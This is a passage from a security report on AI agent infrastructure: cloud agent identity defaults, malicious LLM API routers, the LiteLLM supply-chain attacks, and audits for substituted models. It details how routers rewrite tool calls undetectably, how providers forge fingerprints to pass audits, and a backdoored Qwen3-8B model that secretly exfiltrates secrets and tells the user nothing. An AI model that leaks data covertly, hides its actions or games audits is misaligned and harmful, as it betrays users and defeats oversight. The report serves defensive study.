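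How much an attacker can do with a stolen credential depends on the role it belongs to. AWS offers a starter toolkit that deploys an agent and automatically creates a role for it. Unit 42 found that this role's permissions applied across the whole account. Any agent with the role could run the account's other agents, use any code interpreter, and download any container image. It could also read or alter other agents' memories if it knew each memory store's identifier. The researchers found the identifier in a file after downloading another agent's image. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, the toolkit's role can also include read access to every storage bucket and full access to Secrets Manager, where companies keep passwords and keys.

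If the retailer had deployed its three agents with the toolkit, an attacker with the triage agent's credentials could have called the records agent directly. The cloud account would have allowed the call even if the orchestrator's settings had hidden one agent from the other.

### Microsoft's agent platforms

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID manages identities for agents. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026), an agent identity has no secret or certificate of its own. These credentials belong to a "blueprint", which uses them to obtain a token for a particular agent. Datadog Security Labs explains that a blueprint defines the credentials for all its agent identities. Anyone who stole a blueprint's credentials could therefore probably act as any of its agents. The retailer could limit the damage by giving the triage agent and the records agent separate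 blueprints.

The security firm Silverfort found that an administrator role meant only for managing AI agents could also modify the identities of other applications, according to ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026). If one of those applications had high privileges, the role's holder could take over the company's whole Microsoft environment. An attacker had to hold the role already, so a planted instruction would not have been enough.

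An attacker could exploit a flaw in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, without logging in. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38583 · Microsoft · Azure Ai Foundry* (2026) lists it with the maximum severity score of 10 and describes it as improper access control in agents published to Microsoft 365. ZeroPath reports no known attacks using it and says that Microsoft withholds technical details of flaws in services it hosts, so outsiders cannot tell what an attacker could have reached. Neither Microsoft case shows what an ordinary agent can access by default, so both are weaker evidence on that question than the Google and Amazon studies.

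### Which defaults have changed

Vendors changed some of these defaults, but in other cases they only warned customers about them.

| Default | Vendor's response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore's metadata service required no session token | Since 14 February 2026, newly deployed agents require one | Customers must switch off the old behaviour on older agents; browser and code interpreter tools may still accept both |
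| AgentCore's sandbox allowed domain lookups | AWS corrected its documentation | AWS recommends a private network for full isolation, with a filter on domain lookups |
| AgentCore's starter toolkit created an account-wide role | AWS added a warning that the role is for development and testing | Customers must create a narrower role for production |
| Vertex AI ran agents under a broad service agent | Google documented the behaviour and offered alternatives | Customers must choose another identity |
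| Entra's agent administrator role could take over other applications | Microsoft blocked this on 9 April 2026 | The role can still manage agents |

The date of Microsoft's fix comes from Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID’s New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused*. AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system".

Google has gone further by giving each agent its own identity, which by default covers the model and the agent's own logs, sessions, memories and sandboxes. Google presented this new type of identity at a conference in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Google also ties each token to a certificate in the agent's runtime environment, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. Its services should therefore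 reject a token that is copied and used elsewhere, unless the developer has switched this protection off. But injected code can still make requests from inside the agent's environment.

Developers must request the new identity when they deploy an agent. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* states that agents set up with service accounts still run under the default service agent or a custom account. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announce no change to this between early August and 23 November.

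An identity with fewer permissions would protect the retailer's backups and other agents, but it would not have stopped the parcel attack, which used only a permission the records agent needs for its job.

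## Routers that can read and rewrite model traffic

The operator of the retailer's router could divert a parcel without planting any text in the model's input. Suppose an honest customer asks to change a delivery address, and the model correctly responds with a tool call that writes the new address to the database. The operator replaces the address in that call before passing it on. The records agent receives a well-formed request for a routine edit, and the database accepts the change.

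### Where the encryption ends

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" addresses, stops outsiders from reading or changing data between the two ends of a connection. A developer who uses a router enters its address where the provider's would normally go, which makes the router one of those ends. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes how the router checks the key it issued to the customer, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. The answer comes back the same way, so both the request and the answer are in plain text at the router.

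The operator can therefore read the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the customer records and any password in a file that the agent opens. The operator can also change the model's answer. Stricter certificate checks do not help, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), because they only confirm that the customer has reached the router it chose.

In the article's example of a chain of routers, a developer buys access from a seller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The seller gets its keys from a larger reseller, which sends requests through the commercial router OpenRouter to the company that hosts the model. All four can read and alter the traffic, but the developer chose only the Taobao seller.

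A prompt injection works only if the model follows planted text, but a router's operator can change the model's output after the model has responded correctly. Training the model to resist injections therefore doesn't prevent this attack, and a detector that screens incoming tickets finds nothing because the tickets are harmless. The model might notice a changed address, since the agent loop sends each tool call back to it as part of the next context. But that message also goes through the router, which could restore the original address.

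### What researchers found in 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops and 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, on tasks that involved shell commands, package installations and file edits. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. A router counted as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package.

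The researchers also let the routers handle bait, which consisted of AWS credentials and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the results for each group:

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Planted AWS credentials later used | 0 | 17 |
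| Planted wallet emptied | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers began tampering only after 50 requests. The other injected code only into Rust or Go projects, and only when the agent was in "YOLO mode", which runs tool calls without asking the user. A customer who tried either router briefly would probably have found nothing wrong. Other routers may have had triggers that the researchers' tests didn't set off, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

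The credential figures are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues counted a router if someone later used an AWS credential that had passed through it, but *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that any router further along the chain could have leaked the credential. Copying a secret leaves the traffic unchanged, so a customer who has not planted bait may learn of the theft only when someone uses the secret.

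About 2% of the routers injected code, but that rate cannot be generalized to all routers. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. It also cannot show whether paid routers are safer. Even if the 28 paid routers were a random sample, finding one malicious router among them would be compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 18%, at 95% confidence.

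### How an honest router can expose its customers

An honest router operator may still use a stolen key or forward requests to a careless reseller. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to see what could happen in these cases.

In the first, the researchers leaked one of their OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators visit. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose contents the researchers could have read as owners of the key. They could not always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of resellers had reused the key.

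In the second, they set up decoy routers with known flaws or weak passwords at 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and some became part of the chains that served real customers. They handled about 2 billion tokens in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was already in YOLO mode, so the researchers could have run commands on those users' machines by changing a tool call.

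These experiments show that customers can end up on a stranger's router without knowing it. *The Cost of Proxies* treats them as a measure of how likely a normal router is to use the leaked key or a decoy, but they don't provide that probability because the researchers did not take a set of normal routers and count how many did so.

### What coding agents do with altered responses

An altered tool call harms the customer only if the agent carries it out. Liu and colleagues built a router to test whether four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code, would accept altered calls. At least 99.6% of the calls arrived in a valid format, and none of the programs checked whether they matched what the model had produced. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the altered calls at the next step.

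*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026) tracked altered tool calls through to execution. The researchers recorded a model's responses while an agent fixed a software bug, then replayed the recording with one malicious tool call added at a random point. Replaying the same responses made it easier to attribute any change in the agent's behaviour to the added call.

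They treated each response as a pair (*t*, *a*), where *t* is the explanation that the user reads and *a* is the list of tool calls. With *a*⁺ as the attacker's call, they tested four levels of subtlety:

1. **Substitution.** The router discards the response and delivers only *a*⁺, with no explanation.
2. **Appending.** The router delivers (*t*, *a* followed by *a*⁺). The agent still does the legitimate work, but the explanation does not mention the extra call.
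3. **Polishing.** The router inserts *a*⁺ and has a language model rewrite *t* so that the call sounds like a normal part of the task.
4. **Distribution alignment.** The router generates a new response one token at a time. It draws each token from the mixture *αP*₁ + (1 − *α*)*P*₀, where *P*₁ gives the model's token probabilities when its context includes the attacker's call and *P*₀ gives them when it does not. The researchers set *α* to 0.75.

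The fourth level leaves no edit that a reviewer could see, but the router needs the model's full token probabilities at every step. Its operator would normally have these only for a model it runs itself.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls at any level. Each combination of agent and level covered 1,200 runs, with 400 handwritten malicious calls on each of three tasks. The first tests let the agents act freely, but more restrictive settings did no better. Claude Code's "plan" mode, for example, tells the model not to change anything, which has no effect on a call the model never made. Some agents have a second model review risky actions, but by default the review request goes through the same router.

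The researchers did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so the 0% does not apply to a user who reads each command carefully, though that user might still miss a well-disguised malicious one. Across four models, the attacks reduced the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so a developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed might not notice anything.

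The three tasks are too few to represent software development, and the researchers invented the malicious calls themselves. The results show what a hostile router can do to these agents, while Liu and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how often routers in one market attempt such attacks.

### What routers deliver, permit and bill

Wu and colleagues reported more reassuring results in November 2026. They sent ordinary programming and setup requests through 20 routers offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and screened the answers for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. Software flagged 107 answers for review, including 16 from the official services, and the researchers judged all of them harmless. None of the 3,332 router responses they analysed contained a confirmed injection.

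This does not contradict the earlier survey. Wu and colleagues chose services with English interfaces that accepted credit cards or PayPal, which excluded much of the market that Liu and colleagues had studied. They also tested only 20 routers, so they could have missed the problem by chance. If 2% of all routers injected code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. Their requests were separate questions with no secrets, outside any long agent session, so they might not have set off a trigger like the one for YOLO mode.

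The routers were less reliable about tool permissions. Wu and colleagues declared a dummy tool in some requests and forbade the model to use it. Four routers still returned a total of 30 calls to it, 24 of them from one service. A fifth returned two web-search calls although the request had offered no tools. The official services returned no such calls, and neither did any router when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. The calls could have come from the routers or from something behind them. In either case, an application that runs every tool call it receives, on the assumption that forbidden ones will never arrive, could take an action its developer had ruled out.

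Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. On one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens and three routers counted about 4,417. The extra tokens could come from a long system prompt that the router adds to every request, or the router could be reporting tokens that it never sent to a model. Customers cannot tell from the bill which is true. At the six services where the researchers could compare reported usage with the change in their account balance, the two matched to the cent. One of these six also reported a large surplus of tokens, so its customers pay for the extra tokens even if no model processed them.

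### Checks that a customer can install

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that work without help from the router or provider. A policy gate inspects each tool call before it runs and blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. It is "fail-closed", meaning it refuses whatever its rules do not permit. Anomaly screening scores each call for suspicious features, such as risky shell commands or unusually random text. A transparency log records each request and response, along with the router's address and a hash of the original response.

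| Defence | Plain injection | Substituted package | Triggered injection | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

In a package substitution, the router replaces the name of a software package with a similar name that the attacker has registered. The download still comes from the usual registry, so a gate that checks only domains would miss the attack. The gate's perfect score depends on its list of packages and on the attacker not knowing about its lists. The gate missed every attack when the researchers placed the malicious code on a permitted domain, or in a local script that a harmless-looking command would later run.

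Anomaly screening has the same trade-off as the injection detectors described earlier. At a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, an agent that makes 100 harmless tool calls would set off about seven false alarms. When the researchers lowered the limit on false alarms to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost no substituted packages. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but it takes up only about 1.26 kilobytes per entry and can be used to find out afterwards which sessions went through a bad router.

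The July study also tested an allow-list of domains and packages, which blocked only 31% to 44% of malicious calls. This result differs from Liu and colleagues' mostly because the attacks were different. They tested the gate on malicious downloads and installations, whereas a quarter of the July study's calls planted bugs in the user's code, which often involves no domain or package to check. Between 30% and 44% of the calls the list blocked were harmless.

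The researchers also had a separate model review each call, connecting to it directly instead of through the router. Depending on the reviewer, this stopped 50% to 64% of calls at the first level of subtlety and 39% to 51% at the fourth. Some reviewers also obstructed normal work. About half of the calls that one reviewer blocked at the three subtler levels were harmless.

A list of permitted domains would not protect the retailer against a changed delivery address. The retailer would need software that compares the address in the tool call with the one in the ticket, which the triage agent fetches without going through the router.

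None of these defences stops an operator from reading the traffic. A customer can limit that risk by keeping passwords out of the agent's context or connecting directly to the provider. The customer also cannot prove that a tool call is the one the model produced unless the provider signs its responses or the router can attest to the software it runs. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls.

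### LiteLLM: an honest router with malicious code inside

A company can avoid trusting a router's operator by running the router itself, often with an open-source program called LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the chief executive and chief technology officer of the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how the attackers got in. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised, without fixing which version it downloaded. Every step of the build shared one environment, which also contained permanent credentials for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them. The attackers used these credentials to upload their own packages directly to PyPI, while LiteLLM's public source code remained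 clean.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that a bug in the LiteLLM malware led to its discovery on an engineer's computer. An MCP plugin in the Cursor coding assistant had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware ran whenever a Python program started, and it then launched another Python program, which started the malware again, until the computer crashed.

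The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and queried the cloud metadata service for credentials. It encrypted this data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If it found credentials for Kubernetes, a system for managing many machines together, it tried to install a backdoor on every machine in the group.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports an exposure of about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's time is probably more reliable, since PyPI received the uploads and imposed the quarantine. As with the tampered Cline package, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole router, were safe because the image used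 specific, preset versions of its dependencies.

In August, the security firm CloudSEK analysed about 434,000 files that it believed the attackers had captured. It linked the files to more than 2,500 organisations, but The Hacker News (2026) stresses that these organisations were potentially exposed, not confirmed victims.

The published accounts describe stolen credentials, not altered tool calls. But both malicious versions had code in the part of LiteLLM that handles model traffic, so the attackers could have altered calls too. Liu and colleagues cite the case as an example of that danger. They attribute the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of a private one with the same name. LiteLLM's account points instead to the stolen publishing credentials.

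LiteLLM rebuilt its release system and began signing its Docker images. On 21 October 2026, attackers got malicious code into another release, version 1.107.0. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to a file that the company had accidentally published in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but did not revoke the key, and an attacker later used the key to get into LiteLLM's code repositories.

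This time the official Docker images were also malicious. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's own release system had built and signed the bad version, so customers could not have detected it by checking the signature. The malware also took the provider keys stored in the router's database. The package was on PyPI for just under two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

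A company that runs its own router also has to keep it up to date. Until a fix in August 2026, any user with a valid key to a LiteLLM router could make it send its provider keys to a server of the user's choice, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. Installing every update immediately is also risky, as the three malicious releases showed. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, for example, three days old, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. A three-day cooldown would have kept out all three malicious versions, because each was gone from PyPI within hours.

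## Checking that a hosted model is the one that was ordered

A router or provider can cheat a customer by answering with a cheaper model than the one it sells, even if it alters no tool calls. The retailer would still get fluent summaries and valid tool calls, but could not tell from the output which model produced it.

### What the customer is paying for

Zhou and colleagues define service integrity as a match between what the customer ordered and what the service delivers and bills. Let *M*\* be the contracted model, *S* the system that actually answers, and *x* any request in the customer's workload. Service integrity requires

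*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ *ε* and *c*(*S*, *x*) = *π*(*τ*(*x*)).

In the first condition, *S*(*x*) and *M*\*(*x*) are probability distributions over complete answers, including any hidden reasoning. *D* is a distance measure that both parties have agreed on, and *ε* allows for small numerical differences between hardware. In the second, *τ*(*x*) is the number of tokens the service actually processed, *π* is the published pricing formula, and *c* is the amount billed.

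The first condition compares distributions because models choose their words partly at random. One model can summarise the same ticket in two ways, and two models can produce the same summary, so a single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. Swapping the model breaks this condition, as does heavy quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. Misreporting the token count breaks the second condition. This is hard to notice when reasoning is hidden, because the customer never sees the reasoning tokens, which often outnumber the answer's tokens by more than ten to one.

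A service can also meet one condition and break the other. Some of the routers that Wu and colleagues tested may add a long system prompt to each request. If they do, the bill can be correct even though the added instructions change the answers.

### Why a seller might switch models

The main motive for substituting a model is price. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports input prices between $0.05 and $5.00 per million tokens across 16 commercial models. A reseller that charged for the most expensive model and served the cheapest would pay a hundredth of the expected cost for input. It could also switch models for only some requests, which is harder to detect. A substitution can also have an innocent cause, such as a configuration error or an unannounced update by the provider.

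A substitute model could also make an agent easier to hijack. Resistance to injected instructions varies between models, so a published attack success rate applies only to the model that was tested. If the retailer chose a model because it ignores injected instructions, a switch could remove that protection without any change to the retailer's software.

The link between model substitution and prompt injection is an inference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, comparing three unofficial resellers with the official services. The resellers' scores for harmful answers ranged from slightly below the official figure to nearly double it. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 83.82% on the official service and about 37% at all three resellers. But the safety tests used harmful requests and did not measure whether models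 obey instructions hidden in outside data.

Switching even a small share of requests to a weaker model could help an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a router switches one request in ten, someone who files 20 tickets has an 88% chance that the weaker model will read at least one of them.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a check that a customer can run without the provider's help. The customer sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. A two-sample test then assesses whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

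The test needs a measure of how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token or character. If *k* is this count, the test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD = (average *k* within the reference's answers) + (average *k* within the service's answers) − 2 × (average *k* between the two sets).

If the same model wrote both sets, answers are about as similar between the sets as within them, so the statistic is close to zero. To find out how large it could be by chance alone, the customer can repeatedly shuffle all the answers, split them into two new sets and recompute it. At the usual 5% level, the difference is significant if the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

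With an average of ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical mark to text. This means it typically detected these changes about three times in four. Complete changes of model were easier to detect, and the test missed only some swaps between close relatives in the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. The 77.4% figure comes from comparing tokens. Power against quantisation and watermarking was lower with only plain text, which is often all that a commercial service provides.

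A customer can download an open model to use as the reference. For a closed model, a customer checking a reseller can use the official service as the reference. A customer checking the official provider can only compare its answers with earlier ones, which could reveal a change but not whether the original model was the one ordered.

### What the audits found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that nine companies offered for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the services did not match the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. The researchers accepted either full or half precision as genuine, so ordinary half-precision serving does not explain the failures. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that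 passed, though the researchers state that the company did not see the work before publication.

Later audits also found mismatches. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 model endpoints at the three resellers they studied, and 11 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, mostly endpoints advertised as expensive closed models. These rates do not show a trend, because the audits used different tests and the 2024 audit covered established hosts of open models, while Zhang and colleagues chose unofficial sellers.

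An honest provider can also fail these checks. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five small models with each of three system prompts, leaving the weights unchanged. Model equality testing wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases (67%). For three of the models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to cause this error. The rank-based uniformity test, which ranks the service's answers against a local copy's probabilities and checks that every rank is equally common (*DiFR*, 2025), gave 8 false alarms.

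Wang and colleagues propose identifying a model by which tools it chooses instead of what it writes. In each of 20 situations, they offer it several tools that could do the same job, such as three calendar services, and repeat the offer 50 times. Their test gave one false alarm in the 15 cases (7%) and told apart all 630 pairs of different models. It also works when a service returns a tool call without text, as can happen with agents.

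The other tests' alarms were false if the aim was only to detect a substituted model, because the model was the right one. But its answers had changed, and under Zhou and colleagues' definition a large enough change breaks service integrity. A retailer might care about a hidden system prompt as much as a substituted model, since both can alter how its agents treat a ticket. Model equality testing accepted one of nine services sold through the router OpenRouter, while the tool-choice test accepted seven. Wang and colleagues could not confirm which verdicts were right, because the providers do not disclose what they run.

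### Fingerprints that cost one token

A model asked for a random number favours some numbers over others. In *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026), Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times when asked for a number between 1 and 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. The study used such biases to fingerprint models. It recorded how often each of 165 models gave each answer to ten small tasks, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, in four languages.

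To check a service, the customer repeats the questions and measures how far the answers are from the claimed model's fingerprint. A stricter limit on this distance rejects more services that run the claimed model but accepts fewer that run a different one. The equal error rate, measured at the limit where both mistakes are equally common, was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers.

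Even the lower rate can lead to unfair accusations. If 10 of 100 services are fakes and a customer checks all 100 with the 120-question version, the test would catch about nine fakes and wrongly flag nine or ten honest services.

The published rates may also be optimistic, because they come from comparing two halves of the same set of answers. Matching was less accurate when the reference and the tested service came from different providers, which is the situation most customers face. Of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, 10 differed by more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. Bruckner stresses that authorised quantisation or an update could explain such gaps. The method also excludes models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off.

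### Forging a fingerprint

A month earlier, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* how a dishonest provider could prepare for an audit. They fine-tuned small models to imitate larger ones on the kinds of questions that auditors ask. In this scenario, the provider knows the type of question and the test method but not the exact questions.

The researchers tried this against model equality testing and LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to a few carefully designed questions. The table shows how often each small model passed as the larger one.

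| Small model posing as larger one | LLMmap, before | LLMmap, after | Model equality test, before | Model equality test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as 7B | 12% | 95% | 6.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | 4% | 76% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini as Medium | 6% | 80% | 43.3% | 60.0% |

The forgery usually worked against LLMmap when the models were from the same family, though two of the three imitations failed in about a fifth to a quarter of attempts. Against model equality testing, it raised the success rate by only 7 to 17 percentage points, and much of its apparent success came from the test failing to reject the unmodified small model. Imitations of a larger model from another family had success rates of only 0% and 6% against LLMmap. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the most capable commercial models.

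Zhang and colleagues did not test single-token fingerprints, but their mathematical analysis suggests that a small update can make a weak model imitate a strong one over a narrow range of questions, though not on all questions. Requests for random numbers and colours are a narrow range, so a provider might be able to train a weak model to answer them as the strong one would. Bruckner argues that customers can always reword the questions, but left testing this to future work.

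New questions helped expose an imitation in a small experiment by Wang and colleagues. A model trained to copy another's tool choices passed when tested on situations it had practised but failed on 12 new ones. However, the forged models in the table also faced questions they had not trained on, and many still passed. An auditor may therefore need a different kind of question, not just new wording.

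Fang and colleagues check a model's identity by asking it about obscure facts. Near the limit of its knowledge, a model often gives the same wrong answer every time, and other models are less likely to give that answer. The auditor can keep generating new questions of this kind. In tests on 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense and wrongly flagged none of the genuine models. Checking GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

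A provider can also send some requests to the real model and the rest to a substitute. The tool-choice test missed a substitution once the real model handled 40% to 50% of requests, depending on the models involved. In simulations, Fang and colleagues' method for mixed traffic detected 95% of cases in which only 15% of requests went to a substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) first corrects for settings that shift all the answers, then looks for individual answers that remain unlikely for the claimed model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates in advance how many queries an audit needs to detect a given level of mixing. All of these methods have trouble detecting a provider that recognises the test questions and sends only those to the real model.

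A failed check gives a customer reason to investigate, but a passed check is only weak evidence that the model is the right one if the provider prepared for it. The retailer could make preparation harder by writing private test questions from old tickets, with personal details removed, and mixing them with its normal traffic. It could also measure how well the model performs its task. The forged Gemma model's fingerprint had improved, but it still scored 38% on a general knowledge test, against 59% for the model it imitated.

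### Evidence from inside the model

Stronger checks use information that only the provider has. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, the intermediate numbers it passes to the next layer. A different model produces different activations even when it gives the same answer.

TOPLOC, one of the systems that Zhou and colleagues review, has the provider publish a compact record of the model's activations with each answer. A verifier with access to the same model can recompute the activations and compare them with the record. TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, which stays similar when the numbers are similar. An ordinary hash would not work because arithmetic can differ slightly between computers running the same model, and any difference gives a new hash. Liu (2026) reports in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* that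 TOPLOC can detect a changed model, prompt or numerical precision, and adds about 8% overhead to running the model.

Timing matters in these schemes. If the verifier asks for internal evidence only after receiving an answer, the provider can serve a cheap model to customers and run the real one to answer the verifier. In Liu's protocol, the provider must therefore commit to its evidence first:

1. The provider extracts the 32 strongest features from the activations at each position in the text.
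2. It hashes these records, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. It sends this hash with the answer.
3. The verifier picks positions at random and requests their records.
4. The verifier checks that the records match the hash and resemble those of the advertised model.

The protocol rejected all 17 substitutes and imitations that Liu tried, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. It added at most 2.1% to running time when the provider processed 32 requests together, but 18.5% for a single request. A provider could still pass by sending the customer a cheap model's answer and running the model that was ordered only to produce the records. In Liu's setup this saved only 3% of the cost of honest service, so there is little financial reason to do it, but someone who wanted to change the answers for another reason would not be deterred.

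Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed AFTUNE, a version for closed models. The provider publishes a hash of the model and records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The customer later chooses some blocks, and trusted hardware at the provider recomputes them without revealing the weights. Liu puts the overhead of this approach at 14% to 83%.

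A zero-knowledge proof gives a mathematical guarantee that the provider did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers it used. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, builds one layer by layer. If *h*ₗ₋₁ is the input to layer *l* and *W*ₗ its weights, the provider proves that

*h*ₗ = *f*ₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁; *W*ₗ),

where *f*ₗ is the calculation that the layer should perform. Each proof includes hashes that commit the provider to the layer's input and output. The output hash of one layer must match the input hash of the next, so the provider cannot join parts of different calculations. Another published hash ties the weights to the advertised model. For a 12-layer model, the proofs take up only about 83 kilobytes.

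Producing these proofs is very slow. Wang estimates that a proof takes about 14 minutes for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Jin and colleagues cite up to 15 minutes for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model under another system, zkLLM. If every token took that long, proving a 100-token ticket summary would take about 25 hours. Liu estimates that such proofs require 1,000 to 10,000 times the resources of ordinary computation. They might be practical for an occasional high-stakes decision, but not for an agent that makes eight model calls to change an address.

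Customers cannot use any of these methods, or hardware attestation, without the provider's cooperation, because the provider holds the weights and activations and must produce the evidence. Of the service-integrity defences in Zhou and colleagues' review, customers can run only model equality testing by themselves, and it cannot be used to check the bill. CoIn, a system for auditing hidden reasoning tokens, detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but it also needs records from the provider.

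### When the ordered model is the compromised one

A company can avoid resellers by downloading an open model and hosting it itself, but it then has to trust whoever published the weights. In October, *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) showed how a publisher could abuse that trust. The two researchers, from the software security company JFrog, trained Qwen3-8B to send a secret from its environment to an outside server when a conversation began and it could run commands. The model then answered the user normally and did not mention the leak.

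The model behaved harmlessly in chats without tools, so a company that tested it only that way would have found nothing wrong. The researchers also wrote four system prompts that forbade the behaviour and tried each with five tool-calling formats. The model leaked the secret in all 20 trials. However, it had been trained on all five formats, and the experiment covered only one small model in a laboratory. The result shows that such an attack is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

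This attack works without an outsider planting text in a ticket, so an injection detector has nothing to find. Scanners that check model files for malicious code would also miss it, because the file is safe to open and the harmful behaviour comes from the weights.

An identity check cannot help either, because it only compares the service with the ordered model. If the ordered model *M*\* is itself compromised and the provider serves it faithfully, the distance between *S*(*x*) and *M*\*(*x*) is zero. The service passes model equality testing, its activations match, and a zero-knowledge proof correctly confirms that the harmful weights produced the answer. Wang explicitly excludes poisoned training data from the threats NanoZK protects against.

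The check is more useful if someone replaces a clean model with a tampered copy. Gao and colleagues' test detected a fine-tuned Llama model more than half the time, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and the test used Wikipedia articles. But they had updated the whole model, while Haryati and Zychlinski used a small add-on to the weights, which may be harder to detect.

Testing a model with real tools before deployment could expose some hidden behaviours, but not all. Haryati and Zychlinski cite SilentCall, a similar attack in which the model behaves correctly until a chosen year. Their own attack needed a secret the model could reach, software that ran the model's commands without confirmation, and a network route out. It sent the secret out through domain lookups, which Unit 42 had also used to get data out of Amazon's sandbox. When Haryati and Zychlinski allowed lookups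 only for approved domains, the secret stayed inside, and the refused lookups served as a warning.

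## Attacks through the shared servers that host models

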